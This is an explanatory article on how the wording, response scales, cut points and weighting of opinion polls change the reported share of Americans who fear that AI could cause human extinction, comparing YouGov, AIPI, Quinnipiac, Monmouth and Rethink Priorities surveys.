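# How question wording changes what polls find about AI and human extinction

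## What have polls asked about AI and human extinction, and how far apart are the answers?

Opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) and human extinction try to measure how many people believe that AI could wipe out humanity, or worry that it might. The fear is that AI systems will become more capable than people and escape human control, or will enable someone to kill on an enormous scale. Pollsters raised the subject well before chatbots were widely used. In 2017, the polling company Morning Consult found that 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of 45 surveys updated until January 2024.

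Pollsters asked more questions about AI and human extinction in 2023. That spring, technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published the CAIS statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI Impacts lists three surveys that had asked the public about the statement itself by late July.

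Published figures for public belief in the danger run from 4% to above 80%. The lowest comes from Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank that polls Americans on policy questions. The highest comes from *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the launch announcement of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for caution in AI development. Two surveys by the polling firm YouGov (2025, 2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) fall in between. The last column below gives the headline percentage, the single figure that a pollster or newspaper reports from a question, usually by adding several answer options together.

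| Pollster | Date | Decisive words | Response scale | Headline percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Single most likely cause of human extinction | Pick one cause from a list | 4% |
| YouGov | August 2025 | "Most likely to cause human extinction" | Pick up to three causes from a list | 16% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | AI causing human extinction within 50 years | Likelihood, from "not at all likely" upwards | 22% (at least moderately likely) |
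| YouGov | March–April 2026 | AI "will cause the end of the human race" | Four levels of concern, plus "not sure" | 45% (very or somewhat concerned) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Four levels of concern | 73% (very or somewhat concerned) |
| AIPI | July 2023 | AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event" | Extremely, very, somewhat or not at all likely | 83% or 86% |

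### The parts of a poll question

The stem of YouGov's spring 2026 question, the text before the answer options, begins "How concerned, if at all, are you" and goes on to the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Those closing words are the named outcome, the event that respondents have to picture. A "catastrophic event" is a much broader outcome than the complete end of humanity, since a person can expect a catastrophe and also expect nearly everyone to live through it.

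Question stems also differ in what respondents have to report and in how strongly the wording links AI to the outcome. YouGov's question asks how respondents feel about the outcome, while some others ask how likely it is. YouGov's wording is "will cause", whereas Quinnipiac University Poll describes its own question with the words "could potentially threaten", which is a much weaker claim.

Some questions also specify a time period. YouGov's 2026 question did not, so one respondent may have been thinking of the next decade and another of the year 3000. Rethink Priorities raised this problem about an earlier YouGov question on the likelihood of extinction, which also gave no period. In its own survey, it asked separately about the next 10 years and the next 50 years.

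The response scale, the ordered set of answer options, follows the stem. YouGov offered "very concerned", "somewhat concerned", "not very concerned" and "not at all concerned", plus "not sure", which is not part of the order. Some pollsters instead use a forced choice, in which respondents must pick one or a few items from a list. A person who thinks AI is fairly dangerous but nuclear war is more so may then never be counted as worried about AI. Others ask whether respondents agree or disagree with a statement. Some people tend to agree whatever the statement says, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

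Of YouGov's 1,099 respondents, 18% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 22% not very concerned, 16% not at all concerned and 18% not sure. The shares add up to 101% because YouGov rounds each one. To report a single headline percentage, somebody has to choose a cut point, the place on the response scale above which answers count towards that percentage. On a four-step scale of concern, the customary cut is between "somewhat" and "not very", which gives 18 + 27 = 45%.

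The data don't determine that choice. A cautious writer could count only the "very concerned" and report 18%. A less cautious one could also count the "not very concerned", on the grounds that they are still a little concerned, and report 67%. That would stretch the ordinary meaning of "not very concerned", but counting the same point on a scale can seem natural when it has a different label.

How a pollster treats "not sure" matters almost as much. YouGov offered it as an option and kept the people who chose it in the total. If YouGov had left them out, the base would have been the 83% who gave an opinion, and 45% would have become 45 ÷ 83, or 54%. Using the lower cut point as well would have given 67 ÷ 83, or 81%. The same answers to the same question can therefore produce figures from 18% to 81%.

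Surveys also differ in how many people take neither side. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September figures, 73% were concerned and 25% were not, which leaves about 2%, compared with YouGov's 18%. Presumably some people who would choose "not sure" in a YouGov survey take a side in one like Quinnipiac's, but the published totals do not show which side.

Headlines can also hide how likely respondents thought an outcome was. AIPI reported that voters "believe" AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. In the breakdown in AI Impacts' catalogue, 28% called this extremely likely, 25% very likely, 33% somewhat likely and 7% not at all likely, so the largest group of believers chose the mildest option above "not at all". The first three shares add up to 86%, the figure in AIPI's list of findings and in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). AIPI's opening paragraph gives 83% without explanation,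 but the breakdown supports 86%.

A headline percentage sometimes combines answers to more than one question. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presented a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The 25% in the title is the share of voters who thought so and did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

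### Two kinds of evidence about wording

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the difficulties of opinion surveys to two central issues, whom to ask and what to ask them. It warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. All three can differ between polls at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of a difference in results comes from the wording.

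Pollsters can isolate the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment, which randomly gives respondents different versions of a question. Suppose that 2,000 people take a survey, and a random half read about "the end of the human race" while the other half read about "a catastrophic event". Both halves answer in the same week, after the same news and the same earlier questions. Because the split is random, they should also be similar in age, politics and prior views on AI. With 1,000 people in each half, chance can still produce a gap of about 4 points. If the second half's result is 20 points higher, the gap is too large to be chance, and the difference in wording is what explains it.

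Researchers have used this design in surveys about AI for years. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire from a survey of the US public, specifies that respondents were equally likely to be assigned to each experimental group. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a survey that gave AI experts different versions of a question about extinction, one of them limited to the next hundred years. In 2023 the median answer to each of the three versions was 5% or 10%, so the wording made little difference to the experts' median. That result may not hold for the public, but the same design would work in a public poll.

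A split-ballot experiment measures the difference between two wordings, but it doesn't show which one comes closer to what people really think. It also covers only the wordings that somebody thought to test, and most of the questions in the table have never been compared in the same experiment.

The remaining evidence comes from comparisons between polls, which are plentiful but much weaker. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of US adults expected AI to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities put a similar question to the public and got 48%. Its researchers found several possible reasons for the gap. Monmouth had polled earlier, interviewed 805 people to Rethink Priorities' 2,444, and offered fewer gradations between good and harm. It had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind. AI Impacts'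 catalogue adds that Monmouth interviewed by phone, while Rethink Priorities worked online. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 39-point gap, and the two surveys don't show how much each one did.

The same goes for the 28 points between YouGov's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73%. The two polls name different outcomes and have different shares of people without an answer. They were also about six months apart, and Quinnipiac opens its release by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Surrounding questions may also contribute, because earlier questions or introductory text can change later answers, which survey researchers call a context effect. In YouGov's questionnaire, the extinction question comes thirtieth, directly after one on whether to trust AI or military leaders with decisions about deadly force.

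Some comparisons are better than others. Rethink Priorities' 4% and 22% come from the same people in the same survey, so neither the date nor the sample can explain why one is more than five times the other, although question order might have had some influence. YouGov did the interviewing for the 16%, the 45% and AIPI's 83% or 86%, so it is hard to attribute that spread to differences between polling firms' methods. The match is still imperfect, because AIPI's figure describes voters while YouGov's own two describe adult citizens.

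### Panels, weights and margins of error

Most of these polls draw on an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. YouGov runs its own. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,523 people through Prolific, an online pool popular with academics, and kept the 2,444 who agreed to take part, answered the questions and passed its attention checks. People who volunteer for surveys are not a random sample of the country, so pollsters weight the answers, counting members of under-represented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population on chosen traits. If people without a college degree make up 60% of the population but only 40% of the sample, each of them gets a weight of 1.5. YouGov weighted its 2026 sample by gender, age, race, education, region, past voting, party and voter registration. Its weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent could count almost a hundred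 times as much as another. Rethink Priorities used a related method, multilevel regression and poststratification. Its researchers estimated from the sample how each kind of person answers, then applied those estimates to the known make-up of the US population. Neither method can correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as an interest in reading about AI. Calling people at random avoids relying on a panel of volunteers, though it still misses people who hang up. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used this approach, with live interviewers, in May 2026.

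The margin of error is the most that chance in sampling should move a percentage from the true population figure, by convention in 19 samples out of 20. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*), or 3.0 points for YouGov's 1,099 respondents. Uneven weights make a sample less informative, and the usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights around a mean of one. YouGov gives *s* as 0.809, so the factor is 1.29 and the margin grows to the ±3.8 points that YouGov prints, about the same as for a simple random sample of 660 people. With an opt-in panel, even this margin assumes that within each weighted group, people who joined the panel think much like those who did not. Two separate polls with margins of 3.8 points can differ by about 5 points through chance alone, much less than the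 29 points between YouGov's own 16% and 45%.

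## Does it matter whether the question says catastrophe, threat to humanity or extinction?

The highest figures for public fear of AI come from questions about something milder than certain human extinction. AIPI asked about "a catastrophic event" (83% or 86%), and Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten human survival" (73%). Anyone who expects AI to wipe out humanity should say yes to both, but so can many people who don't expect that, so weaker wording should produce higher percentages. The polls support this less clearly than one might expect, partly because AIPI combined weak wording with an unusual response scale.

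### What the words commit a respondent to

Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will end the human race could truthfully say yes if a pollster asked whether it *could*, but would have to say no if asked whether it *will*. "Potentially" adds almost nothing to "could", but "eventually" removes any time limit, which can make a large difference. An event with a 0.1% chance of happening each year has a 39% chance of happening at some point in 500 years.

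A 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 573 Americans how likely AI was to cause widespread harm within ten years. The question followed an introduction that defined a global risk as one that could significantly affect at least a tenth of the world's population. About 28% put the chance above 60%, which supports saying that about 28% think AI probably will cause such harm. But 79% put it at 5% or more, so the same answers also support saying that at least 79% think it *could*.

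The word "threat" makes a statement even easier to agree with, because something can threaten humanity for decades without destroying it, as nuclear weapons have. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will one day be dangerous enough to threaten the human race and, if that happens, a 5% chance that the human race will die out. The chance of extinction is then 0.40 × 0.05, or 2%. This respondent can truthfully say that AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race while being 98% sure that the human race will survive it.

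"Catastrophic event" describes a broader outcome than extinction. AIPI's wording set no minimum size, so even a long power failure in winter could qualify. But the wording also included "accidentally", which, read strictly, excludes a terrorist or an army using AI to kill on purpose. On that reading, a respondent who feared only deliberate misuse would have had to say no, though it's doubtful that many people read the question so strictly.

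This logic applies less strictly to worry than to belief, because a person can worry more about a remote chance of extinction than about a much likelier but smaller disaster.

### AIPI's two questions

YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online for AIPI from 18 to 21 July 2023, and AIPI gave a margin of error of 3.3 points. The sample was weighted by gender, age, race, education and region, according to *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), a chart from the market research company EMARKETER.

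For the catastrophe question, the three "likely" shares in AI Impacts' catalogue add up to 86%, which matches one of AIPI's figures but not the other, 83%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because each share could be off by at most half a point, which puts the true total between 84.5% and 87.5%. Leaving out the 7% who gave none of the listed answers can't explain it either, because that would raise the total to 92%.

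A mistake is more likely, and AIPI's launch announcement seems to contain another one. It gives 72% for slowing AI development down and 8% for speeding it up, but the catalogue has 72% and 12% for one question and 82% and 8% for another. In November 2026, AIPI's home page gave 82% and 8%, which matches the catalogue, but still gave 83% for the catastrophe question.

The 86% includes voters who answered "somewhat likely", and would be 53% without them. The scale had no option for "unlikely but possible", so voters who thought that had to choose between "somewhat likely" and "not at all likely". The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* described the 7% who answered "not at all likely" as thinking a catastrophe "unlikely", which is a much weaker view.

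Asking how likely it is that AI "could" cause a catastrophe creates another problem. A voter who answers "somewhat likely" may mean that a catastrophe is somewhat likely to happen, or only that one is probably possible, which is compatible with putting the chance at 2%. The published answers don't show which of the two voters meant.

AIPI's second figure was that 76% of voters "believe" AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", including 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats. But respondents were choosing between levels of concern. In the catalogue's breakdown, 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. The Washington Examiner's report that 76% "expressed worry" was closer to those answer options.

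The switch from concern to belief probably didn't inflate the number. People are rarely concerned about something they consider impossible, so the 76% presumably believe that AI could pose such a threat. Some of the 18% may believe it too but be unconcerned because it seems far off. But the switch makes the result sound like a forecast, especially in an announcement that also reports 70% agreement with the CAIS statement on extinction.

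AIPI's two results, 86% and 76%, come from the same voters in the same week. The "somewhat" share was 33% both times, so the results differ only at the ends of the scales. For a catastrophic event, 7% chose "not at all", compared with 18% for a threat to the human race. This fits the idea that people accept a broad outcome more readily than a drastic one, but it isn't a clean test because one question measured likelihood and the other measured concern.

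### Why AIPI found 76% and YouGov 46%

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults its own question about concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). Of those surveyed, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. AIPI's figure was 30 points higher, even though YouGov did the fieldwork for both polls.

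Timing explains little of the gap. When YouGov repeated its question in November 2023, 43% were concerned, so AIPI's July poll falls between two YouGov polls with similar results. Differences in the response scales can account for nearly all of the gap, even though "could eventually pose a threat" is also a much weaker claim than "will cause the end".

YouGov offered two levels of concern and two of little or no concern, while AIPI offered three levels of concern and only one of no concern. A slightly uneasy person could tell YouGov they were "not very concerned", as 23% did in April, and not be counted in the 46%. In AIPI's poll, the mildest answer above "not at all" was "somewhat concerned", which counted towards the 76%.

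Counting the same answer options in both polls nearly eliminates the 30-point gap between them. The top two of the four options add up to 46% for YouGov and 43% for AIPI. Counting everyone who chose anything above "not at all" gives 69% for YouGov and 76% for AIPI. YouGov had more people without an opinion, and excluding them from both polls changes those figures to 80% and 81%.

Neither adjustment is perfect. AIPI didn't offer a "not very concerned" option, so slightly uneasy voters had to choose "somewhat" or "not at all", and nobody knows how many of them chose each. If many chose "not at all", AIPI's wording may have drawn more concern than the adjusted figures suggest.

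The polls differed in other ways as well:

- AIPI surveyed voters and YouGov surveyed all adults. Voters tend to be older, and older people worried more about this risk in a Monmouth University poll from January 2023, with 61% of people aged 55 and over worried against 46% of those under 35. If AIPI's sample had 10 points more of the older group and 10 points fewer of the younger one, that would add only about 1.5 points.
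- YouGov's respondents had already answered a question about a six-month pause in AI development, which came with a message in favour of the pause. AIPI's survey included brief arguments about AI policy and a question on whether people felt afraid of AI. If those came first, they could have raised concern too.

The wording may have made so little visible difference partly because YouGov asked about concern over "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Although the question uses the word "will", a respondent can be very concerned about a possibility without expecting it to happen. If YouGov had asked whether people believed that AI *will* end the human race, the difference from a "could" question might have been much larger.

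### The same phrase on a balanced scale

Monmouth University Poll (2023) allows a closer comparison. In late January 2023, its interviewers asked US adults how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". AIPI used the same words for its own result six months later. Monmouth's scale was balanced like YouGov's, and 25% were very worried, 30% somewhat worried, 28% not too worried and 16% not at all worried. The headline figure, which combines the very and somewhat worried, was 55%, 21 points below AIPI's.

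| Poll | Outcome named | Headline percentage | Top two of the four options | Anything above "not at all", among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 55% | 55% | 84% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% | 46% | 80% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 76% | 43% | 81% |
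| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% | 73% | 89% |

Monmouth and YouGov used matching response scales, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the softer wording matters. Monmouth's figure was 55% and YouGov's was 46%, a gap of 9 points. But 13% of YouGov's respondents were not sure, while almost none of Monmouth's said they didn't know. Leaving those people out changes the figures to 56% and 53%, a gap well within Monmouth's margin of error of 5.7 points. This is still weak evidence, because the polls also differed in how they reached people and in the word they used for the feeling. It does suggest that changing "could threaten" to "will end" matters less than the response scale in questions about worry.

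Monmouth had asked the same question in April 2015, when 44% were worried. Wording can't explain the 11-point rise, which is larger than sampling chance would normally produce. Answers to Monmouth's questions on whether AI would help or hurt society, jobs and quality of life barely changed over the same eight years, so the change seems specific to fears about human existence. In 2023, though, the question came after several new ones about ChatGPT and students cheating with it, which might have made some people more anxious.

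AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* also described worry as belief when it reported that 55% of Monmouth's respondents "say AI could eventually pose an existential threat". If Monmouth had asked whether they believed this, the share would probably have been higher, because some of the 28% who were "not too worried" may well have thought such a threat possible.

### Quinnipiac's 73%

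The Quinnipiac University Poll reported on 30 September 2026 that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Nearly every part of this wording makes it easier to express concern. "Future AI systems" covers any AI that anyone may ever build, "could potentially" requires only a possibility, and "threaten" includes cases where humanity survives.

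But Monmouth's 2023 poll found only 55% with equally weak wording and a scale balanced in the same way, so wording can't easily explain the 18-point difference. Opinion may have shifted, or the recent warnings about rogue AI agents may have raised concern temporarily. The share choosing the strongest answer rose the most, from 25% "very worried" to 38% "very concerned".

Quinnipiac's question also leaves open how AI would threaten human survival. An AI system might escape control and attack people, or a government might use AI to design a weapon. In a companion question, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

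So the 73% isn't the share of Americans who fear a machine takeover, and the companion question doesn't measure that share either. Respondents had to choose which danger concerned them more, even if they were deeply afraid of both. The question also used the phrase "harm to humanity", which covers less severe dangers than a threat to survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The figures show that more people chose that danger, but they don't measure how much more worried anyone is.

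### Civilisation, humanity's future and "possibly human extinction"

Other pollsters have asked about even vaguer outcomes. In May 2023, Ipsos surveyed 4,415 Americans for Reuters. According to Ipsos's summary, quoted in AI Impacts' catalogue, 61% believed that AI could have effects beyond anyone's control, "so harmful that it would risk humankind's future". A respondent might have taken that to mean permanent mass unemployment or a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, rather than extinction.

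The question used an agree/disagree format, which can raise the share of people who agree. In this poll, 22% disagreed and 17% were not sure, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. The headline dropped the word "could", and the article's first sentence replaced humankind's future with "human civilization".

Other outlets changed the wording too. Inquirer's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) also dropped "could" from its headline, although the story kept it. Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) turned the possible risk to humankind's future into a threat to "our species". None of these outlets changed the number, so a reader who saw only the headlines would think a majority had called AI a danger to human existence.

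A question that says "could" can still produce a low figure. In March 2023, the polling company Public First asked 2,052 Americans about seven dangers over the next 50 years. According to AI Impacts' catalogue, only 28% saw a real risk that AI could lead to a breakdown in human civilisation, the lowest share for any of the seven. That was less than half of Ipsos's 61%, even though such a breakdown is milder than extinction. Respondents may have taken "real risk" to mean more than a bare possibility, and AI may have seemed remote next to the other dangers on the list. In the same survey, 56% said they were worried about AI.

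In Quinnipiac's May 2023 poll, 54% said that AI poses a danger to humanity and 31% that it will benefit humanity. The poll used neither "could" nor a scale of concern, and a person who expected both danger and benefit had to choose one or give no answer. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) added a "could" that wasn't in the result as AI Impacts lists it, which made the finding sound weaker than it was.

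The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey, reported in Zhang (2019), was an early attempt to include extinction in a general question about AI. It asked 2,000 Americans to suppose that machines might one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and then asked what the overall long-run effect on humanity would be. Twelve percent chose the worst option, "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Another 22% expected the effect to be bad on balance, 27% expected it to be good or extremely good, and 18% didn't know.

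That 12% is hard to compare with the later polls. Because the option said "possibly", people who expected some other terrible result, such as permanent tyranny, could also choose it, so fewer than 12% may have had extinction in mind. But respondents could give only one overall expectation. Someone who thought that advanced AI would probably be good but had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would have chosen "on balance good" or perhaps "on balance bad", yet would have answered yes to a "could" question.

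### The case for asking what AI could do

Whether the public thinks AI *could* cause a catastrophe matters for policy, even if most people think it probably won't. People insure their houses even though they don't expect a fire. A "could" question is a fair way to find out what the public thinks, as long as the pollster keeps "could" in the headline. AIPI did so in both of its sentences, and Quinnipiac's headline referred to a "potential threat to human survival".

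This defence has a limit, because it is easy to agree that something is possible. If a pollster asked whether an asteroid could eventually threaten human survival, anyone who knew what happened to the dinosaurs could say yes. A high percentage on such a question doesn't separate people who see a 1% chance from people who see a 50% chance, or show whether AI worries them more than the asteroid does.

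In late May and early June 2026, about four months before Quinnipiac's release, 27% of the registered voters in Jain's survey thought extinction from AI was likely. The gap between that figure and Quinnipiac's 73% could exist even if nobody changed their mind over the summer, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction could consistently answer "unlikely" to Jain's question and "very concerned" to Quinnipiac's.

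## What does it mean to be concerned that AI will end the human race?

Several of the best-known figures for public fear of AI come from questions that use the word "concerned", and pollsters leave respondents to decide what it means. In YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023, 46% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not at all concerned and 13% were not sure.

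With 20,810 respondents, the margin of error is only about 0.7 points before adjusting for weighting. But a larger sample wouldn't show what the 46% meant by their answer.

### Likelihood, severity and anxiety

Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who wrote up Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, pointed out that people could read YouGov's question in at least three ways. An answer could reflect how probable someone thought extinction was, how concerning they thought it would be if it happened, how anxious they felt about it, or a mix of the three.

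People who say they are concerned that AI will end the human race don't necessarily think it is more likely than people who say they aren't. Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 2% chance of it. Anna answers "very concerned" because a 2% chance of everyone dying is terrible, while Ben answers "not very concerned" because 2% is small. Carla thinks the chance is 40%, but she also answers "not very concerned" because she expects it to happen long after her own death. The headline percentage of concerned people would include Anna but not Ben or Carla, even though Ben thinks extinction is just as likely as Anna does and Carla thinks it is far more likely.

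The subject of human extinction may also lead people to report more concern. Telling a pollster that you are "not at all concerned" about the end of the human race can sound as if you wouldn't mind it, so some people may choose a higher answer to make clear that they would mind.

Researchers who study attitudes to climate change face the same mixture. *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2020) describes a "hierarchy of concern" made up of personal worry, general concern, perceived severity and perceived likelihood. The idea comes from *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern*, by the psychologist Sander van der Linden (2017). On this view, a poll that measures one of the four can't substitute for one that measures another.

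Other answers to YouGov's surveys give some idea of what people mean by "concerned." In YouGov's *AI* (2026), the spring survey that found 45% concerned about the end of the human race, extinction was far from the top concern. This suggests that most people weren't thinking only about how bad an outcome would be. The survey asked about 15 other possible results of AI, using the same four levels of concern and showing each respondent a random ten of them. It also asked employed people about their own jobs.

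| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% | 81% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 28% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% | 45% |
| Losing one's own job, hours or pay (employed people only) | 14% | 22% | 36% |

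Hardly anyone can believe that fake videos are worse than human extinction, yet more than three times as many people were very concerned about them than about extinction. Even societal biases, which had the lowest total of the 15, came 20 points above extinction. Most respondents must therefore have considered something besides severity, presumably how likely or how close each danger seemed. People already see deepfakes on their phones. Some may still have answered as Anna did, but they can't be typical.

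The last row of the table shows that people were far more concerned about jobs in general (76%) than about their own (36%), even though losing your own job is worse for you than a stranger losing theirs. Part of the gap is there because AI is more likely to replace some jobs than to replace yours. The word "concerned" may also contribute, since people can be concerned about a problem in the world without feeling that it threatens them. Many of the 45% may be concerned about extinction in that way.

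How likely people think extinction is doesn't fully explain how concerned they are. A follow-up poll by YouGov in April 2023 asked about likelihood and concern separately. It found that 62% of people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. Religious people may expect such an end without dreading it, and others may see no point in worrying about something nobody could prevent. For AI, the totals were almost the same, at 44% for likelihood and 46% for concern. These were not necessarily the same people, since those who thought extinction was likely but weren't concerned would be offset by those who were concerned but thought it was unlikely.

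Fear seems to be a smaller part of this concern. At the start of its spring 2026 survey, YouGov asked Americans to select every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. "Cautious" came first with 54%, followed by "concerned" with 47%, while 23% chose "scared". When offered both words, about twice as many people called themselves concerned as scared. The question was about AI in general, so it doesn't show how many people are scared of extinction.

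### Worry in daily life

In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities tried to avoid the ambiguity by asking separately how likely people thought extinction was and how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. On the second question, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said they worried a lot or more.

Rethink Priorities repeated the worry question on 2 and 3 June, shortly after the CAIS statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, had put extinction in the news. This time 68% worried at most a little. Since April, the share who didn't worry at all had fallen from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount had risen from 21% to 24%. Elsey and Moss also calculated how often a randomly chosen person from June would be more worried than one from April, counting ties as half. The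 result was 52%, where 50% would mean no difference. The statement and its coverage therefore had at most a small effect on everyday worry.

The difference between Rethink Priorities' 28% and YouGov's 46% can't be attributed to the word "concerned" alone. YouGov asked about concern that AI will end the human race, while Rethink Priorities asked about worry in daily life over the negative effects of AI in general. The response scales also differed.

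However, asking about the negative effects of AI in general should have produced a higher figure than asking about extinction alone, because it also covers worries about jobs, privacy and cheating in schools. If people answered consistently and the two samples were comparable, no more than 28% of Americans can have worried a fair amount about extinction from AI in their daily lives. At least 18 of YouGov's 46 points would then have come from people who said they were concerned when asked but worried little or not at all from day to day. The strongest answers differ in the same direction, with 19% very concerned about extinction and about 7% worrying a lot or more about anything to do with AI.

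The true share who worried about extinction every day was probably well below 28%. Elsey and Moss found that worry was most strongly linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good, less strongly to believing that AI might cause extinction within 50 years, and least to believing that AI would become more intelligent than people. They suggested that a danger such as job loss is easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may dwell more on problems they can do something about. Another explanation they gave is that a question about good and harm covers every complaint anyone has about AI, including extinction.

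The 46% could still have been sincere. Elsey and Moss acknowledged having no figures on how much people worry about other issues, so nobody knows whether 28% is unusually low. Most people probably don't spend much of the day worrying about nuclear war, but they would still want their government to prevent one. A headline about concern can give the impression that nearly half the country is frightened, and the worry question is mainly useful for correcting that impression.

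Research on crime has found a similar gap. Since 1982, the British Crime Survey had asked people in England and Wales how worried they were about crime, and in 2003–4 it added questions about how often and how intensely they worried. *Reassessing the fear of crime*, a research note comparing the two methods, found that few people worried often and that the older questions overstated everyday fear. It proposes treating worry about crime as a diffuse anxiety about risk. Many of YouGov's concerned respondents may feel a similar unease about AI, which they notice mostly when someone brings it up. The comparison is limited, because ordinary life rarely prompts fear of extinction in the way a walk home at night can prompt fear of crime.

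Different people may agree with the words "worried" and "concerned." In Monmouth University's January 2023 poll, which asked how worried people were, those aged 55 and over were more worried than those under 35. YouGov found the opposite when it asked about concern three months later. In its follow-up poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The wording is only one possible reason, since the pollsters also reached people differently and asked about different outcomes. Older people who join an online panel may be unusually comfortable with technology. Given the conflicting results, it is unsafe to conclude that older Americans are either more or less fearful than younger ones.

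### Replacing AI with "a technology"

YouGov has also asked its question without mentioning AI. Its *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 US adult citizens, between 18 February and 1 March, how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The answers were 14% very concerned, 26% somewhat concerned, 26% not very concerned, 19% not at all concerned and 14% not sure. YouGov reported totals of 41% concerned (one point more than the sum of the rounded shares) and 45% not concerned.

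A month later, 45% were concerned when the question named AI, more than when it asked about technology in general. By strict logic, the broader question should have produced a figure at least as high, because AI is a technology, and anyone concerned that it will end the human race has a reason to be concerned that a technology will. Nuclear weapons are also a technology, and 66% of Americans were concerned about them ending humanity in April 2023, so at least 66% should have been concerned about technology in general.

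The 4-point gap between "a technology" and AI could be chance, because the combined margin of error for the two surveys is about 4.7 points. The 25-point gap between "a technology" and nuclear weapons is far too large to be chance, although opinion may have changed in the three years between the polls. The most likely explanation is that people respond to whatever example comes to mind. This survey had already asked about computers, the internet, smartphones and television, and most people thought each had been good for society, so they may not have thought of hydrogen bombs when asked about "a technology".

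YouGov had noticed something similar in April 2023, when 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending from any cause and 46% about AI ending it. It called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. But the fallacy applies only to judgments of probability. Extinction from AI can't be more probable than extinction from any cause, but it can be more upsetting to think about, because people can picture it and blame someone for it. If respondents were reporting a feeling, the two results are consistent.

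Immediately before the extinction question that produced the 41%, YouGov asked how likely it was that "a technology" would eventually become more intelligent than people. That description fits AI better than anything else, so many respondents probably had AI in mind when they reached the next question. If so, the 41% and the 45% are close because both questions were effectively about AI, and the 41% doesn't show that Americans fear technology in general as much as they fear AI. A split-ballot experiment could have tested this, but YouGov used the two wordings in separate surveys.

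### Concern as a guide to priorities

The word "concerned" can be useful even though it is ambiguous. Governments consider more than likelihood when deciding which dangers to prepare for, and a sensible ranking would combine the chance of each disaster with the damage it would do. A 2% chance of killing 8 billion people means 160 million deaths on average, so Anna's answer is reasonable. A question that asked only whether extinction was likely would group her with people who think the idea is nonsense.

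Feelings about a danger can also predict what people want done about it. Gregersen and colleagues cite research on global warming in which personal worry was more strongly linked to support for public action than less emotional judgements of risk were. The evidence for AI is more limited. Rethink Priorities found that people who worried more, and people who thought extinction more likely, were more likely to support a pause in AI research. Both links were less certain for support of a federal agency to regulate AI.

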